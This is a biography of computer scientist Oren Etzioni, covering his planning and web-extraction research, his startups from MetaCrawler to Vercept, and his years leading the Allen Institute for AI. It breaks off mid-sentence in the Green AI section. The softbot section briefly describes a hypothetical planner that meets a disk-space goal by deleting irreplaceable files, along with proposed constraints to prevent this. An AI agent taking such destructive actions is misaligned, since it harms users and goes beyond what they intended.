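# Oren Etzioni: A Professional Biography

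## Doctoral work and university research, 1986 to 2013

Oren Etzioni (born 1964) is an American computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence and the web. He taught at the University of Washington in Seattle for more than two decades and founded several companies while he was there. He then became the first chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up. Later he founded TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that built a tool for detecting political deepfakes, which are images, video or audio made or altered with AI to pass as real.

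The main dates of his academic career:

- June 1986: bachelor's degree from Harvard, where he was the first student to major in computer science.
- January 1991: PhD from Carnegie Mellon University, under the machine learning researcher Tom Mitchell.
- February 1991: assistant professor at the University of Washington, and associate professor from September 1996.
- 2005: founder and director of the university's Turing Center, which worked on web search and language processing.
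- January 2014: leave from the university to run AI2.
- October 2020: professor emeritus.

The dates up to 1996 come from *Vitae*, Etzioni's CV from the late 1990s, and the emeritus date comes from AI2's *Oren Etzioni*. The Paul G. Allen School's profile, *Oren Etzioni, Professor Emeritus*, credits him with helping to pioneer metasearch, online comparison shopping, machine reading and open information extraction. AI2's page has almost the same wording, so the list is probably his own. This section covers the last two, which were university research. His earlier thesis was on a quite different problem.

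### PRODIGY and the cost of learned rules

Etzioni did his doctoral work on PRODIGY, a planning program that Jaime Carbonell and Steven Minton conceived at Carnegie Mellon as a testbed for machine learning. A user gives PRODIGY a starting state, a goal, and a set of actions, each with its preconditions and effects. The program works backwards from the goal. It picks an action that would achieve the goal, turns that action's unmet preconditions into new goals, and continues until every remaining precondition is already true.

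*Integrating Planning and Learning* (Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues, 1995) illustrates this with a drill press. Before the press can drill a hole in a metal part, the part must have a small guide spot and the press must be holding both the part and the right bit. Each of these conditions becomes a goal, and the planner must choose which goal to take first, which action to use and which drill bit. After a wrong choice, it must back up and try again, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

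Control rules are if-then statements that reduce this search by making the planner select, reject or prefer an option. In the drill press example, one rule is that if two parts need holes and one is already in the press, the planner should work on that one first.

A person can write such rules by hand, but explanation-based learning produces them automatically by turning one solved problem into a general rule. The learner takes a decision from a finished search and proves, from the definitions of the actions, why it succeeded or failed. It then drops every detail of the example that the proof did not use. The remaining details form a condition under which the same outcome must follow. *Explanation-Based Learning* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1989), which Etzioni co-wrote, contrasts this method with inductive learning, which generalises from data and needs little prior knowledge.

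Learning a rule can slow the planner down even if the rule is correct, because the planner has to test it at every decision where it might apply. Suppose a rule takes 2 milliseconds to test and the planner tests it 1,000 times while solving a problem, for a total of two seconds. If the rule applies on ten of those occasions and saves 100 milliseconds each time, it saves only one second.

Minton's remedy, a version of the system called PRODIGY/EBL, estimated how much time each rule saved and how much time it took to use, then discarded rules that took more than they saved. Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, a review of Minton's book on the system, reports that only about a fifth of the rules were typically kept. With those, PRODIGY ran two to three times faster across three test domains: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a machine shop.

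Etzioni wanted to know why this worked in Minton's domains when explanation-based learning failed in others. His answer was that the method depends on finding nonrecursive explanations, and *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (Etzioni, 1990) set this out as a formal theory.

Suppose, for example, that the goal is to pick up the bottom block of a tower. The proof that a plan works repeats the same step for each block, because removing a block requires it to be clear, which requires removing the block above it. A rule learned from a tower of three therefore mentions three blocks and does not cover a tower of four. The learner needs a separate rule for each height, and the rules for taller towers have longer conditions, which are slow to test. A proof of failure can avoid this repetition. A robot arm that already holds a block cannot pick up another, whatever else is on the table, so a single rule that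 is quick to test covers towers of any size.

Zito-Wolf used the theory to explain why, oddly, most of the useful rules in Minton's results came from failed choices and clashes between goals, and few from successes. Explanations of success tend to be recursive, unlike explanations of failure.

If the good explanations are short and do not loop, as the theory holds, a learner may not need solved problems to find them. Etzioni's program STATIC uses only the definitions of the actions and runs before PRODIGY attempts any problems. For each kind of goal, it works out which actions could achieve it, what those actions require, which actions could achieve those requirements, and so on, ending a branch wherever a goal would recur inside itself. It then searches the resulting finite map for choices that are bound to fail and writes control rules to avoid them.

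Etzioni (1991) found that, in Minton's own domains, STATIC acquired its rules 26 to 77 times faster than PRODIGY/EBL. Those rules sped up PRODIGY up to three times as much as PRODIGY/EBL's example-based rules did. He also derived a condition under which STATIC guarantees that solving time grows polynomially, rather than exponentially, with problem size.

These results are strong, but they come from small problems. Zito-Wolf called PRODIGY's domains "simple micro-worlds", and Etzioni's PRODIGY colleagues Carbonell, Gil and others (1990) note in *Designing an Integrated Architecture* that some problem spaces do not permit purely static learning. A learner that ignores examples also has no way to predict which situations will come up, so it may load the planner with rules for ones that never do. Etzioni built a hybrid with Alicia Pérez to address this weakness. In Pérez and Etzioni's *DYNAMIC*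 (1992), training problems show where the planner needs a rule, and STATIC's style of analysis supplies it.

Experimenters usually stop a planner that runs past a time limit, and the choice of limit can bias comparisons. In a 1994 technical note, *Statistical Methods for Analyzing Speedup Learning Experiments*, Etzioni and a co-author reanalyzed his 1990 data using tests that remove this bias. Most of the speed-ups, but not all, were statistically significant.

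### Softbots

At Washington, Etzioni began applying planning outside micro-worlds. In the fall of 1991 he launched a project on softbots (software robots), programs that carry out a user's goal by operating other software or websites. The project was motivated partly by a dispute about method with Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT who held that AI should study robots acting in the physical world. Etzioni replied in 1993 that a computer network is also a real environment, one that people use and care about, and that researchers can work in it without first solving vision or building a robot arm.

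*A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes the system Etzioni built with his colleague Daniel Weld and their students. The user states a goal, and the program works out how to achieve it. The paper's running example is "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU", which a user enters by filling in a form. The program translates the form into a logical statement: for every file that is a memo, has the budget as its subject and does not contain the word "draft", deliver that file to a person named Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon.

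First the softbot has to find out who Mitchell is. Its records may list only one Mitchell at CMU, but there could be others. Many AI and database systems of the time made a "closed world" assumption, treating anything not on record as false, which would have led to constant mistakes on the internet. So the softbot runs `finger`, a standard command that looks up users at a site, gets the full list of Mitchells there, and asks the user to choose if it finds several. Although its knowledge overall is incomplete, the softbot keeps a record of which parts are complete, and it now adds its list of Mitchells at CMU to that record.

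The softbot then plans the delivery, using descriptions of what input each service takes and what it returns. A directory called netfind returned e-mail addresses, but required the person's city or institution. To reach someone whose institution is unknown, the planner therefore adds steps to search bibliographic databases for a technical report by that person, read the institution off the report, and feed it to netfind. PRODIGY reasoned backward in the same way about drill bits, but the softbot must execute some steps to learn what the later ones should be. If a service is down, the softbot backs up and tries another route.

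A vague request could send the program searching the whole internet, so it first estimates how much work a search would take and asks the user for more detail if it would take a lot. Etzioni and Weld found that the program worked best with partly constrained requests, such as one for an alert when a certain person logs in to any machine in one university department. Their article shows that the design ran, but gives no success rates or timings.

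They did see a danger in it. In their example, a planner given the goal "Reduce disk utilization below 90%" could satisfy it by deleting irreplaceable files. The planner's guarantee that its plans achieve the goal doesn't prevent this, because plans that achieve the same goal can have different side effects. A companion paper that year proposed two kinds of constraint. One forbids disturbing certain things and overrides the user's goals. The other tells the program to put things back afterwards, but is dropped if it conflicts with a goal. None of this was running when the 1994 article appeared, and the article described the subject as needing much more work.

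The National Science Foundation gave Etzioni its Young Investigator award in 1993, two years into this project, and the foundation's grants paid for part of the softbot work. The Internet Softbot was one of five finalists for a *Discover* magazine software award in 1995.

The design required someone to write a logical description of every service, which was feasible for a few dozen Unix tools but not for the web. Etzioni's group moved to narrower programs, including MetaCrawler and ShopBot, which soon led to companies. His students took up other parts of the problem. Oren Zamir grouped search results into clusters by the phrases they shared, and Mike Perkowitz studied websites that rearrange themselves according to how visitors use them. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) elected Etzioni a Fellow in 2003. Given the date, the honour must rest on his planning,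 softbot and early web research, since his best-known academic project had only just begun.

### Reading the web

That project was KnowItAll, which aimed to answer questions that a search engine can't because no single page contains the answer. *A Probabilistic Model of Redundancy in Information Extraction*, by Downey, Etzioni and Soderland, gives as one example the question of which universities have active biotech research, and in which departments. To answer it, a program has to extract facts from many pages and combine them.

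Earlier extraction systems learned from examples that people had to label by hand for each new subject. KnowItAll started from sentence patterns that work for any subject. In "cities such as Boston, Los Angeles, and Seattle", "such as" marks what follows as names of cities, and the same pattern works for scientists or films. Etzioni, Soderland and colleagues (2005) describe in *KnowItAll* how the system used Google queries first to find candidates and then to verify them. Verification relied on counts. If Boston is a city, a phrase like "city of Boston" should appear in a fair share of the pages that mention Boston. In its first major run, the system collected more than 50,000 names without any hand-labelled examples.

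Patterns make errors, however, and the system needed a probability that a given extraction was true. Repetition is the obvious clue: a statement that turns up on forty pages is a better bet than one that turns up once. How much better? Downey and colleagues (2005) answered with a model of balls in an urn. Each ball has a statement written on it, and a common statement is on many balls. Reading a sentence from the web is like drawing a ball, noting what it says and putting it back. Let $C$ be the set of true statements, $E$ the set of errors, and $s$ the total number of balls. If statement $x$ has come up $k$ times in $n$ draws, the probability that it is true is

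$$P(x \in C \mid k, n) = \frac{\sum_{r \in \text{num}(C)} \left(\frac{r}{s}\right)^k \left(1-\frac{r}{s}\right)^{n-k}}{\sum_{r \in \text{num}(C \cup E)} \left(\frac{r}{s}\right)^k \left(1-\frac{r}{s}\right)^{n-k}}$$

Here $\text{num}(C)$ lists how many balls carry each true statement. The numerator adds up the ways a true statement could have come up exactly $k$ times, and the denominator does the same for all statements, true and false.

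An urn holds ten balls. Two true statements appear on three balls each, and four errors appear on one ball each, so each draw has a 0.3 chance of producing a given true statement and a 0.1 chance of producing a given error. If a statement comes up once in five draws, the relative weights are 2 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴ = 0.144 for its being true and 4 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.262 for its being an error. The probability that it is true is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.262), or 35%. That probability rises to 68% if the statement comes up twice and 89% if it comes up three times. Each further appearance multiplies the odds that it is true by about 3.9.

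The number of draws also matters. Two sightings in five draws give a 68% probability that a statement is true, but two in ten give only 38%, because a true statement should have come up more often in ten draws. Earlier methods that simply raised confidence with each sighting did not account for this.

The model assumes that true statements recur more often than individual errors do, and that the draws are independent. A false claim that websites copy from one another violates both assumptions. The full model partly addresses this by using several urns, one for each extraction pattern, so that agreement between different patterns counts for more than repeats of the same one. It also has to estimate how many balls each statement has in the urn. On extraction without labelled examples, the model's log likelihoods (a measure of how well its probabilities matched the truth) were on average 15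 times better than those of the two previous methods. Where labelled examples were available, it did about as well as standard classifiers. The paper won a Distinguished Paper award at the 2005 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

KnowItAll still needed someone to name the categories or relations of interest in advance. In *Machine Reading* (2006), Etzioni, Michele Banko and Michael Cafarella argued for dropping that requirement. They defined machine reading as the automatic understanding of text without human supervision, in which a program builds a connected body of beliefs from whatever it reads. The paper set out a research agenda and did not report a finished system. In 2007, AAAI gave Etzioni its Robert S. Engelmore Memorial Award, which recognizes applied AI and service to the field rather than a single paper.

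One part of the agenda, which the group named open information extraction, was to extract statements from text as triples (thing, relation, thing) without a list of relations fixed in advance. TextRunner (2007) was the first large attempt at this. A slow, accurate parser analysed a small sample of sentences, and simple rules labelled the triples from these sentences good or bad. The labelled triples were used to train a fast classifier that needed only parts of speech. The classifier then made a single pass over the whole collection, and the urn model scored each triple by the number of different sentences it came from.

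Banko and colleagues compared TextRunner with KnowItAll on nine million web pages. For ten relations chosen beforehand, TextRunner's average error rate was 12%, compared with 18% for KnowItAll. The larger gain was in breadth, since KnowItAll needed a separate run for each relation, while TextRunner collected them all at once. In *Open Information Extraction from the Web*, Etzioni, Banko and colleagues (2008) drew on this work to predict that over the next decade web search would increasingly move beyond keywords, towards systems that sift through documents for the user.

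Even so, much of TextRunner's output was poor. From a sentence like "The bank took responsibility for the loss", such an extractor could return (the bank, took, responsibility), which omits what the bank took responsibility for. ReVerb, which Anthony Fader, Stephen Soderland and Etzioni published in 2011, fixed much of this with two constraints. The first requires the relation to be a phrase that begins with a verb and, where words such as "responsibility" follow the verb, ends with a preposition, so the program treats "took responsibility for" as a unit. The second requires the phrase to occur with many different pairs of things across a large collection of text, which rules out long phrases that fit only one sentence. On 500 sentences from the web, ReVerb more than doubled the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects both how many of the correct statements a system finds and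 how many of the statements it returns are correct. More than 30% of ReVerb's extractions were at a precision of 0.8 or higher, compared with almost none for earlier systems.

A couple of hand-written constraints beat a trained classifier by a wide margin, which suggests that the earlier extractions were rough. Even the improved triples fall well short of the understanding that the 2006 paper called for. ReVerb extracts what a sentence asserts but does not determine whether the assertion is true or what follows from it. Some of Etzioni's students worked on those gaps. Alex Yates worked on recognising when two names or phrases mean the same thing, and Stefan Schoenmackers worked on drawing inferences from extracted facts.

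Etzioni received two further honours in 2022, both for older papers. The Association for Computational Linguistics gave a test-of-time award to a 2012 paper that he co-wrote, and the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on intelligent user interfaces honoured *Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (2003), by Ana-Maria Popescu, Etzioni and Henry Kautz. The 2003 paper took a more cautious approach than the web-reading work. It defined a class of questions that a program can provably translate into the correct database query, and presented a system, Precise, that answered those questions and asked the user to rephrase any others. Over 80% of several hundred test questions fell inside the class.

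## The companies he founded and backed, from MetaCrawler to Vercept

Most of Etzioni's companies grew out of his research at the University of Washington, and he usually started them with students or colleagues. Other firms bought all the companies described here, and in at least three cases the buyer later shut down the product.

### MetaCrawler

By 1995 the web had over a dozen search engines, each covering a different part of it, so people often typed the same query into several. That year Erik Selberg, one of Etzioni's graduate students, created MetaCrawler to do this for them. MetaCrawler, an early metasearch engine, sent each query to other engines and merged their answers rather than keeping its own index of the web.

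MetaCrawler rewrites a user's query in the format each search engine expects and sends it to all of them at once. In 1995 it used six engines, including Lycos, WebCrawler and Yahoo. The engines score their results differently, so MetaCrawler rescales the scores to give each engine's top result 1,000 points. If several engines return the same page, it lists the page once and adds up the points. A page with 600 points from Lycos and 700 from WebCrawler gets 1,300, which puts it ahead of a top result that only one engine returned. Selberg and Etzioni (1996), in *The MetaCrawler Architecture for Resource Aggregation on the Web*, compare this to letting the engines vote.

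MetaCrawler could also load every page on the merged list, drop the dead ones and check that the rest contained the right words. This step was optional because it raised the average wait from 26 seconds to 139.

The service also recorded which links people clicked. In *Multi-Service Search and Comparison Using the MetaCrawler*, Selberg and Etzioni analysed 50,878 queries from the service's first three months. Lycos had returned 35% of the links that users followed, more than any other engine, so a person using Lycos alone would have missed almost 65% of them. That figure probably overstates the gap between the engines, because MetaCrawler took at most 25 results per query from Lycos and some of the missing pages may have been further down the list.

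By November 1996 MetaCrawler was handling more than 150,000 queries a day. It depended on the goodwill of the operators of other search engines, who could have blocked it. Selberg and Etzioni suggested running a copy on each user's machine, because its queries would then be hard to distinguish from a person's.

The rights to MetaCrawler went to Netbot, Etzioni's first company, and then in 1997 to Go2Net, a small internet company in Seattle. Under Go2Net, MetaCrawler became the leading metasearch site, according to Traffick's *Pushing the Metasearch Envelope*. Etzioni joined Go2Net as chief technology officer in May 1999. InfoSpace took over Go2Net, including MetaCrawler, in 2000.

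### ShopBot, Netbot and Jango

ShopBot, which Etzioni and Daniel Weld built with Robert Doorenbos, applied the same approach to shopping, querying many online shops at once and listing their prices. MetaCrawler had a hand-written module for each search engine, which was practical for six engines but not for every shop on the web. ShopBot instead learned how to use each shop from the shop's home page address and a general description of the product type, such as software or music CDs.

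ShopBot started by following links from the shop's home page to find search forms, and discarded any with fields for things like a phone number. It then searched for a nonexistent product, "qrsabcdummynosuchprod", to get an example of the shop's "not found" page. Next it searched for several popular products. If a result page did not resemble the "not found" page, ShopBot treated it as listing at least one product, somewhere among the menus and advertisements.

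ShopBot could find the products on a page because shops usually describe all their products in one format and start each description on a new line. It removed the header and footer shared by every results page and reduced each remaining line to its layout, such as "text, link, text". It then scored each layout by how many of its lines contained text, a price or other required details, and took the highest-scoring layout to be the shop's product format. If the site had several search forms, ShopBot tried them all and kept the one with the best score. Learning a shop took 5 to 15 minutes, but ShopBot did this in advance, so users didn't have to wait.

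In *A Scalable Comparison-Shopping Agent for the World-Wide Web*, Doorenbos, Etzioni and Weld (1997) asked seven people who were new to online shopping to find the best prices for four software products. The three who used ShopBot took 13 minutes and 20 seconds on average. Two who had only the Netscape browser's search tools took 58 minutes and 30 seconds. The other two, who also had a list of the twelve shops ShopBot used, took the longest, at 112 minutes and 30 seconds. The researchers suspected that checking shop after shop was tedious and led to mistakes. ShopBot's users found the lowest average price, or tied for it, on three of the four products. The difference in time was large, but groups of two or three people are too small to give reliable averages.

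In a more informative test, someone who did not know the program found ten software shops with search forms, and ShopBot could use all ten. The researchers had studied four of them while designing the program, and they had to give it the address of the search form at one shop. ShopBot's main weakness for shoppers was that it could not tell a product from its upgrade, so cheap upgrades appeared at the top of the list.

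Etzioni and Weld founded Netbot in May 1996 to turn this research into a product. *Netbot shops the Internet's myriad malls* (Baker, 1997) reports that four venture capital firms invested more than $1 million, and that the University of Washington licensed technology to the company and held shares in it. Netbot's product was Jango, a program that worked alongside the user's web browser. The university announced that Jango covered books, music, wine and a few other categories at its test release. It gathered reviews as well as prices, usually in under a minute, and could fill in a shop's order form.

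Netbot planned to make money by selling sponsorships to manufacturers and advertising to retailers, so the shops that Jango compared would also have been Netbot's customers. The company had little time to test the plan before the web portal Excite bought it for $35 million in October 1997, 17 months after Netbot was founded.

Short biographies of Etzioni also list ClearForest, a maker of software for summarising text documents that Reuters bought in 2007. Business Insider says he "created" it, but gives no title or founding date. It remains unclear whether he founded the company, advised it or invested in it.

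### Hamlet and Farecast

Etzioni's best-known company began on a plane. According to Microsoft, he asked fellow passengers what they had paid for their tickets and learned that some had booked later and paid less. He wanted a program that travellers could use to decide whether to buy a ticket now or wait.

Airlines kept their pricing methods secret, and outsiders could not see how many seats were left on a flight, so the program had to learn from fares alone. Craig Knoblock's group at the University of Southern California collected them with software agents that "would wake up every three hours" and query the web, he said in USC Viterbi's *To buy, or not to buy* (2003). *To buy or not to buy* (Etzioni, Tuchinda and colleagues, 2003) used over 12,000 fares gathered this way in 41 days on two routes, Los Angeles to Boston and Seattle to Washington, D.C. Prices could change seven times in a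 day, and on one Los Angeles flight they ranged from $275 to $2,524.

The program was called Hamlet. Etzioni, Yates and colleagues (2011), in *Performing predictive pricing based on historical data*, a patent that reprints much of the study, explain how it combined three methods:

- **Rule learning.** A program called Ripper found if-then rules in past fares. One rule was to wait if a Los Angeles to Boston fare was at least $2,223 and takeoff was at least 252 hours away.
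- **Moving average.** This method predicted a flight's next price from its prices over the past week, giving recent ones more weight. It advised buying if the prediction was higher than the current price, and waiting otherwise.
- **Q-learning.** This method estimated the long-run value of buying and of waiting at each point, from what had happened to earlier departures of the same flight.

In Q-learning, let $s$ be a flight at a given moment and $s'$ the same flight three hours later. The values are

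$$Q(\text{buy}, s) = -\text{price}(s)$$

$$Q(\text{wait}, s) = \begin{cases} -300{,}000 & \text{if economy sells out by } s' \\ \max\{Q(\text{buy}, s'),\, Q(\text{wait}, s')\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Hamlet averages these values over past departures with the same flight number and the same number of hours left. Suppose it has ten such departures, each with a current fare of $2,500. On nine, the fare later falls to $2,000, and the tenth sells out within three hours. The value of waiting is (−300,000 − 9 × 2,000) / 10 = −31,800, far worse than the −2,500 for buying, so Hamlet recommends buying. The large penalty makes the method very cautious about flights that might sell out. The researchers tried different penalties and kept the one that worked best.

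Ripper then ran a second time, with the recommendations from all three methods as extra inputs, so it could learn when to follow each one. One rule was to follow Q-learning's recommendation to wait over the moving average's recommendation to buy on United fares of $360 or more at least 20 days before takeoff.

To test Hamlet, the researchers simulated 4,488 passengers, one for each fare in their test data. Each passenger wanted a particular flight and first asked about it between 21 days before departure and the day of departure. Hamlet could buy at once or wait, but if economy sold out, it had to buy a business-class ticket. The net saving is the total passengers saved by waiting, minus losses from price rises and the cost of those upgrades.

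| Method | Net saving | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of future fares | $320,572 | 100% |
| Hamlet | $198,074 | 61.8% |
| Ripper alone | $173,002 | 54.0% |
| Hand-written rule | $170,517 | 53.2% |
| Q-learning alone | $152,364 | 47.5% |
| Moving average alone | −$429,364 | −134% |

The moving average did so badly because a third of the passengers who followed it waited until economy sold out. It was still useful as one of Hamlet's inputs, since it showed how the current fare compared with recent ones.

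The fairest comparison is with the hand-written rule, which one of the researchers devised after studying the data and talking to travel agents. Under this rule, a passenger waits if more than seven days remain before departure and the fare is above the lowest price expected from similar flights. Hamlet saved about 16% more than the rule did, a modest gain given its added complexity. In one variation of the test, where most passengers asked early, the hand-written rule did slightly better.

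Hamlet saved $198,074, or 4.4% of what all the passengers would have spent. Nearly 75% of them could not have saved anything, because the fare never fell after they first asked. According to the paper's abstract, 341 passengers saved this amount, but it is the net figure for all 4,488, after subtracting what bad advice cost.

In an April 2003 press release, the University of Washington (2003) had reported higher savings of $283,904 for 607 passengers, or 88.6% of the maximum. The maximum was $320,572 in both cases, so both results probably come from the same test data. Losses and upgrade costs do not explain the gap, because Hamlet saved only $244,868 in the published study even before those deductions. The researchers presumably changed the program or the scoring before the paper came out that August, but they do not discuss the earlier figures.

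Etzioni founded a company on this research in late 2003. It was still called Hamlet, Inc. when he advertised for a data-mining specialist in *Seattle, WA* (Etzioni, 2004). Jay Bartot was the engineering co-founder and Hugh Crean the chief executive. Renamed Farecast, the company opened its website to the public on June 27, 2006, with free predictions for flights from Seattle and Boston to 120 US destinations. By then it had over 50 billion fare observations. In *Farecast.com* (Etzioni, 2006), he wrote that simulations had shown the predictions to be accurate, but that the company was not releasing the details. Hamlet's published test is therefore weak evidence of how well the commercial service worked.

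Microsoft bought Farecast in April 2008 but did not confirm the price. *Microsoft confirms purchase of Farecast travel site* (Romano, 2008) put it at around $115 million, citing a person familiar with the deal. Farecast had raised about $20.6 million, according to Reuters Events' *Microsoft acquires Farecast, reported price tag*. Etzioni told IshiTech that the talks lasted three months and that Microsoft beat a leading online travel company, which he would not name.

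Microsoft built the price predictor into its Bing Travel site, and in 2011 Etzioni said that he was "very pleased" with what the company had done. Microsoft dropped the predictor in 2014. Afterward, Etzioni called Bing Travel "a thin veneer that redirects users to Kayak", a rival travel site, and said that he now used Google's flight search "all the time", according to Signal v. Noise.

### Decide.com

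Etzioni's next company, Decide.com, gave the same buy-or-wait advice about consumer goods. He co-founded it with four students and was its chief technology officer. The site opened in June 2011 with laptops, cameras and televisions, and had added 30 more categories of electronics by that November, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in the University of Washington's *Decide.com in NY Times* (2011).

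Electronics, unlike airline seats, can become cheaper or out of date when a new model comes out. Decide.com therefore gave shoppers the probability of a new release as well as of a price change. According to the University of Washington's *UW CSE startup Decide acquired by eBay* (2013), it mined blog posts, news articles and billions of prices.

eBay bought the company in September 2013 for an undisclosed sum. Decide.com had raised $17 million, and its chief executive, Mike Fridgen, called the sale "positive" for investors but would not tell GeekWire whether it had fetched more than that. All 26 employees moved to eBay except Etzioni, who had just agreed to run AI2. The site closed on September 30. eBay put the team to work on a tool to help its sellers set prices, so technology built to help shoppers pay less went to the other side of the sale.

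### Investing, and Vercept

Etzioni has been a venture partner since 2000 at Madrona, a Seattle venture capital firm that invested in both Farecast and Decide.com. A Madrona partner said that Farecast returned more than five times the firm's early investment (Carlson, 2008, *Outbidding Google and Expedia, Microsoft lands Farecast for $115 million*). Etzioni is also technical director of the AI2 Incubator, a programme that funds and helps start AI companies. It began as a unit of AI2 and later became separate.

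The incubator was the first institutional investor in Vercept, a Seattle company that former AI2 researchers started in 2024. Etzioni was a co-founder and early investor. The other co-founders were Luca Weihs, Ross Girshick, Matt Deitke and Kiana Ehsani, who became chief executive. In January 2025 Vercept closed a $16 million seed round at a $67 million valuation. The venture firm Fifty Years led the round, and the investors included former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean.

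Vercept's product, Vy, was an agent that operated a computer by looking at the screen. A user could describe or demonstrate a task, such as entering data or organising files, and Vy would carry it out in the same programs a person would use. Etzioni had pursued the same goal three decades earlier with his softbots, but a person had to write a description of every service they used. Vy's model was trained to recognise buttons, menus and other parts of a screen and to turn an instruction into actions on them. Vercept said the model was better than those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at finding the right item on a screen.

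Deitke left in mid-2025 for Meta, which had reportedly offered him $250 million over four years. On February 25, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was buying Vercept for an undisclosed price to improve its Claude models' ability to use computers. Ehsani, Weihs and Girshick joined Anthropic, and Vy's users got 30 days' notice that the product would close.

On LinkedIn, Etzioni called the outcome "sad" but praised the team and wished them well. He told GeekWire that he was pleased to have made a positive return but disappointed that "we're basically throwing in the towel" after little more than a year, with so much traction and such a strong team. He was also unhappy with parts of the sale process. According to Dataconomy, he partly blamed the early exit on a failure to hire for the business side.

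Ehsani said the decision was about Vercept's mission rather than money. The company had raised more than $50 million, she wrote, and had a "comfortable runway and a successful product" when the chance to join Anthropic came up. In her view, the two companies had been working towards the same vision in complementary ways. She, Weihs and Girshick told users that the mission had "found a bigger home" and that the deal would let the team go further with AI for personal computing. They also cited Anthropic's focus on safe AI systems that people can steer.

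Seth Bannon of Fifty Years, the lead investor and a Vercept board member, replied under Etzioni's post with a version of Theodore Roosevelt's "Man in the Arena", which gives credit to people who attempt something difficult, even if they fail, rather than to their critics. When Etzioni explained his concerns in more detail, Bannon disputed his assertions.

Ehsani's account suggests that Vercept did not have to sell, which makes Etzioni's disappointment easier to understand. But its cash did not guarantee that it could compete. Vercept had about 20 employees, and OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic were all building agents that do similar work. It is hard to judge from outside whether a bigger sales team would have been enough, especially without knowing Vercept's revenue or the sale price.

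## Leading the Allen Institute for AI, and his public positions on AI risk

Paul Allen chose Etzioni as executive director of his new institute, AI2. Allen's company Vulcan announced the appointment on September 4, 2013, in the press release *Paul G. Allen Appoints Head of Artificial Intelligence Institute*, and Etzioni started that week. AI2 launched in January 2014, when he took leave from the university. He stepped down as chief executive on September 30, 2022.

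### What Allen wanted, and what AI2 became

Allen had backed AI research since at least 2001, when he brought researchers together to design a "Digital Aristotle", a program meant to work like a good teacher. By 2013 the effort had become Project Halo, which was trying to build programs that could learn from science texts and pass high-school biology tests, according to Xconomy's *Paul Allen Hires Oren Etzioni for New Artificial Intelligence Push* (2013). Allen wanted AI2 to go further towards computers that acquire knowledge and reason with it. Etzioni explained what was missing by joking that Watson, the IBM program that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, didn't know it had won.

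AI2 followed the model of Allen's brain research institute, to which Allen had already given several hundred million dollars. Etzioni told Xconomy that AI2 would have an "unencumbered focus", without the pressure for grants, publications or profits found elsewhere. He told GeekWire that it would be "a huge personal failure" if AI2 repeated the fate of Interval Research, an earlier Allen laboratory that had closed in 2000 with little to show.

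Fewer than ten people worked with him at the start. By June 2022, AI2 had more than 200 employees and had published close to 700 papers, according to GeekWire. Those figures came from AI2 itself while Etzioni ran it. The headcount is plausible, since Cause IQ's *Ai2*, which compiles tax filings, lists 245 employees for 2023. The number of papers doesn't measure the importance of the research.

Allen had not announced a budget when he hired Etzioni. In February 2018 he committed $125 million over three years, which doubled AI2's budget, according to Inside Philanthropy's *What's Behind Paul Allen's Big New Give for Artificial Intelligence?* That implies earlier spending of roughly $20 million a year. Part of the money was for Project Alexandria, an attempt to give AI common sense. One sample question was whether an elephant or a basketball would fit through a doorway. Boyle (2018), in *Will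 common-sense AI keep us safer?*, reported that Etzioni presented the project as a way to make AI safer as well as more capable.

In June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Etzioni told Analytics India Magazine that he had become "increasingly impatient with the steady, incremental progress of the field". He announced his departure hours later. He stayed on as a board member and adviser, and became technical director of the AI2 Incubator.

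Peter Clark, who led AI2's Aristo project, served as interim chief executive until Ali Farhadi took over in July 2023. AI2 announced in March 2026 that Farhadi was leaving, and Clark again became interim chief executive. AI2 is now best known for Olmo, a family of language models that it releases along with their training data and code. AI2 spent $145 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*.

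### Aristo, Semantic Scholar and Green AI

Aristo was the direct successor to Allen's Digital Aristotle. It was meant to answer multiple-choice questions from real school science exams, such as whether a magnet, filter paper, a balance or a voltmeter would best separate iron filings from black pepper.

The program ran several solvers on each question and combined their scores. One searched a large collection of text for a sentence that contained both the question's words and one of the answers. Another measured how often the words in the question and the answer appeared near each other, on the theory that "magnet" appears near "iron filings" more often than "voltmeter" does. A third used triples such as (magnet, attracts, iron), which came from the open information extraction that Etzioni's group had developed in Seattle. The newest solvers were language models that other companies had trained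 on general text. AI2 trained them further on exam questions and gave them relevant sentences alongside each possible answer.

In 2016 AI2 offered $50,000 for the program that did best at eighth-grade science, and no team scored above 60%, as Inverse reported. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reported that three years later AI2's own program, Aristo, scored 91.6% on the eighth-grade Regents exam and 83.5% on the twelfth-grade questions. These scores cover only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, not the full exam that students take.

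Most of the improvement came from outside AI2. A solver built on Facebook's language model RoBERTa scored 88.2% on the eighth-grade questions by itself, and all the other solvers together added about three points. AI2 had set a good test and worked on it for years, but general-purpose language models contributed far more to passing it than the methods AI2's researchers had designed for it.

Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for research papers, opened in November 2015 with about three million computer science papers. It applied machine reading to research papers, a narrower problem than reading the whole web. It extracts each paper's authors, references, key phrases, figures and tables, and later versions added a one-sentence summary. Most references in a paper are background, so Semantic Scholar also tries to identify the few that point to work the new paper uses or extends. In *Identifying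 Meaningful Citations*, Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni (2015) trained a classifier to find these using clues such as how often the text mentions the earlier work. Readers can then see which later papers built on a result, which a citation count does not show.

*Green AI*, by Roy Schwartz, Jesse Dodge, Noah Smith and Etzioni, first appeared in 2019. The four authors objected that researchers were buying small gains in accuracy with enormous amounts of computing. They proposed that every paper report the number of floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, needed to produce its result, and that reviewers judge efficiency along with accuracy. They broke the cost of a result $R$ into three factors:

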